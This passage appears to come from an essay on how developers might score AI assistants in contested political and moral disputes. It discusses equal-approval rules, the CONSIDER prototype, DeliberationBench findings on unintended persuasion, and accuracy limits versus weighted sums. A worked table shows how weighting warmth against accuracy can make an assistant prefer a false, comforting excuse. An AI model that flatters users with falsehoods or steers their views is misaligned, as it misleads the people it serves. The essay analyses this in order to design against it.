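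The rule works well for the coal dispute, since an answer can describe both the harm to the climate and the higher bills. The Dreyfus affair shows that it can also be hard to decide who counts as a side. Stray and colleagues suggest a method that would guarantee a place to any like-minded group above a certain size. If an answer can represent five sides, the group must make up a fifth of the population. In early 1895, Dreyfus's family and the few others who thought him innocent would have fallen far short of that.

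This weakens the researchers' reply to another objection, that treating unequal groups equally preserves the inequality between them. They answer that their rule gives a minority's approval as much weight as the majority's, but this helps only minorities large enough to count as a side. Their other two arguments don't depend on a group's size. They argue that people often disagree about which side has more power, and that an assistant that favoured one side would drive the other to a different source.

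### Disagreement that clarifies values

Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, think that moving people toward the middle of a scale is the wrong goal for disputes over issues such as abortion and war. Someone who goes from 7 to 4 on an immigration scale may have reconsidered her view, but she may also be tired or deferring to an authoritative machine. They propose value clarification instead, which succeeds if the user better understands what she values and exactly where she disagrees with a coherent opponent, whether or not she changes her mind.

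Their prototype, CONSIDER, runs on Meta's Llama 3 and has five stages:

1. The user chooses a topic and narrows it to a concrete question.
2. The AI asks what she believes, why, and how strongly, then writes a summary for her to correct.
3. A separate AI agent writes a profile of someone who holds an opposing view, including that person's core values and non-negotiable commitments.
4. Another agent argues with her from that profile. It asks questions and tries to separate disputes about facts from conflicts between values.
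5. Further agents analyse the conversation and show her where the two sides agreed and disagreed, and which values mattered most.

The researchers fix the opponent's profile before the argument starts because a chatbot that makes up its position as it goes may drift toward the user's. The design follows John Stuart Mill's argument that an opposing view is worth hearing even if wrong, because answering it helps you understand your own.

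So far, CONSIDER is an idea with working software. Sixteen experts tried it at a seminar in February 2026 and discussed its risks, including that users might treat the conversation as a contest and that criticism might make them hold their views more firmly. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues report no experiment on whether users understand their values better afterwards, feel less hostile or become more willing to talk to real opponents. They also give no numerical measure of value clarification, which a developer would need to train an assistant for it.

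CONSIDER suits cases like the coal dispute, where the two sides might discover that they accept the same forecasts and disagree only about how much household bills matter compared with the climate.

CONSIDER is less suited to Ruth and Paul. The prototype can't search for evidence, and its instructions are to explore users' factual claims without necessarily disputing them. People emit far more carbon dioxide than volcanoes do, but if Paul says the reverse, the chatbot might ask what would follow if he were right. The last stage also rates users' "epistemic humility", partly by how far they acknowledged uncertainty, so Ruth could get a low rating for being as confident as the evidence warrants.

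During the Dreyfus affair, reflecting on his values with an assistant could have helped a user see whether he put the army's honour above justice for one man, as some of Dreyfus's opponents did. He would still not have known from this who wrote the document used to convict Dreyfus.

### Standards for answers, with no target for attitudes

A developer could also stop scoring users' attitudes and score only the assistant's answer to the question it was asked. For example, the developer could require the assistant to make true statements, select evidence representatively and not try to steer the user. The same answer to the same question would get the same score, even if one user changed her mind and another didn't.

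OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes a principle called "Seek the truth together", under which models should help users make their own decisions and avoid steering them with an agenda. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec OpenAI's "formal framework for model behavior", but a written rule is not evidence that the models follow it.

One objection is that answers change minds even when nobody intends them to. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, had 4,088 Americans talk with one of six popular models. Three quarters discussed policy proposals, and the rest discussed travel. The models had no instructions to persuade, but about 44 percent of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. Their answers to questions about US politics moved by an average of 0.94 points on a scale from 0 to 10,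 though some of that is ordinary variation in how people answer the same question twice.

These changes may have been improvements. Hewitt and colleagues compared them with the results of deliberative polls on the same proposals. A deliberative poll surveys a random sample of citizens before and after they read balanced briefings, discuss them in small groups and question experts. Average opinion tended to move in the same direction in the polls and the chatbot conversations. But the deliberative polls on US politics narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points, while the conversations left it almost unchanged.

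The researchers offer this comparison as a warning system for models that move people in unexpected directions, and say that developers shouldn't train models to match the polls. Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt explain in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* that a model could move people in the right direction with faulty arguments or by telling only one side of the story. A developer could therefore set standards for answers and still monitor how users' opinions change, without rewarding the assistant for changing them.

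Under such standards, Ruth and Paul would hear the same account of the evidence, and the assistant would gain nothing by weakening Ruth's belief. The two people in the coal dispute would learn what each date would cost. In early 1895, the assistant would have reported that the court was unanimous and had met behind closed doors, and by 1899 it would have reported the forgery.

The main drawback is that the assistant may leave mistakes uncorrected. If a user never asks what her opponents think, an assistant that answers every question accurately may never discover that she is wrong about them. The relocation argument still applies, although whoever sets the standards judges only answers.

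### Accuracy as a limit or as part of a sum

A developer who wants both accuracy and warmth has to decide what happens when they conflict. One method is to add them together:

score = *k* × (change in accuracy) + (change in warmth)

The weight *k* is the number of points of warmth that one point of accuracy is worth. The other method treats accuracy as a limit. The developer first rules out every reply that makes the user less accurate, then chooses the warmest of the rest.

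Suppose a user has read leaked emails showing that officials closed polling stations to lower turnout. She is 95 percent confident that this was their motive, and the evidence justifies that confidence. The table gives invented effects for four possible replies to her, and the third reply is true.

| Reply | Change in accuracy | Change in warmth | Sum, *k* = 1 | Sum, *k* = 2 | Allowed by the limit? |
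|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The buildings were probably unsafe | −10 | +18 | 8 | −2 | No |
| The officials probably had mixed motives | −2 | +8 | 6 | 4 | No |
| Most of the party's voters never heard about the closures | 0 | +3 | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| The emails show what the officials wanted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

With equal weights, the false excuse wins. If accuracy counts double, the milder excuse about mixed motives wins instead. If accuracy counts triple, the true reply about voters wins, but a reply that was one point less accurate and seven points warmer would beat it. At any weight, a modest gain in warmth can outweigh a small enough loss of accuracy. Under the limit, the reply about voters wins however warm the excuses make her feel.

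The limit has its own weakness, because it doesn't reward gains in accuracy. Suppose one reply tells Paul about the evidence on warming, which improves his accuracy by 15 points and lowers his warmth by one. Another changes the subject to fishing, which leaves his accuracy unchanged and raises his warmth by six. The limit allows both, so the assistant would choose the fishing reply, which raises his warmth more. Adding the two changes with equal weights would favour the reply about the evidence, by 14 to 6.

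A stricter limit would solve this by allowing only replies that are nearly as good for accuracy as the best one. The limit should apply only to claims that come up in the conversation. Otherwise, the assistant would lecture Paul about the climate when he asked about fishing.

Developers would also need a small margin for error, since a harmless reply may appear slightly harmful in a test. They should measure this margin from the evidence rather than from the user's position after the last conversation, because a margin of two points per conversation could add up to 20 points over ten.

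A developer could combine the same limit with equal approval. In the example about global warming, the limit would exclude the answer that gave both views equal support, and the developer would use equal approval to choose among the remaining accurate answers. People like Paul might approve of all of these answers less.

An accuracy limit isn't enough for the coal dispute because there is no correct closing date. The assistant could make the two people warmer toward each other by persuading both to accept 15 years, without making either person's beliefs less accurate. The developer would need another limit, such as a rule against pressing users to change their position on a question of value.

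A strict limit on lost accuracy also makes errors in the reference standard more serious. If a developer in early 1895 had treated the court's verdict as the truth, any reply that made readers doubt Dreyfus's guilt would have counted as a loss of accuracy. A weighted sum could still have allowed such a reply if it scored well enough on warmth, but a strict limit would have prevented the assistant from ever telling readers that the army had shown the judges a secret file.
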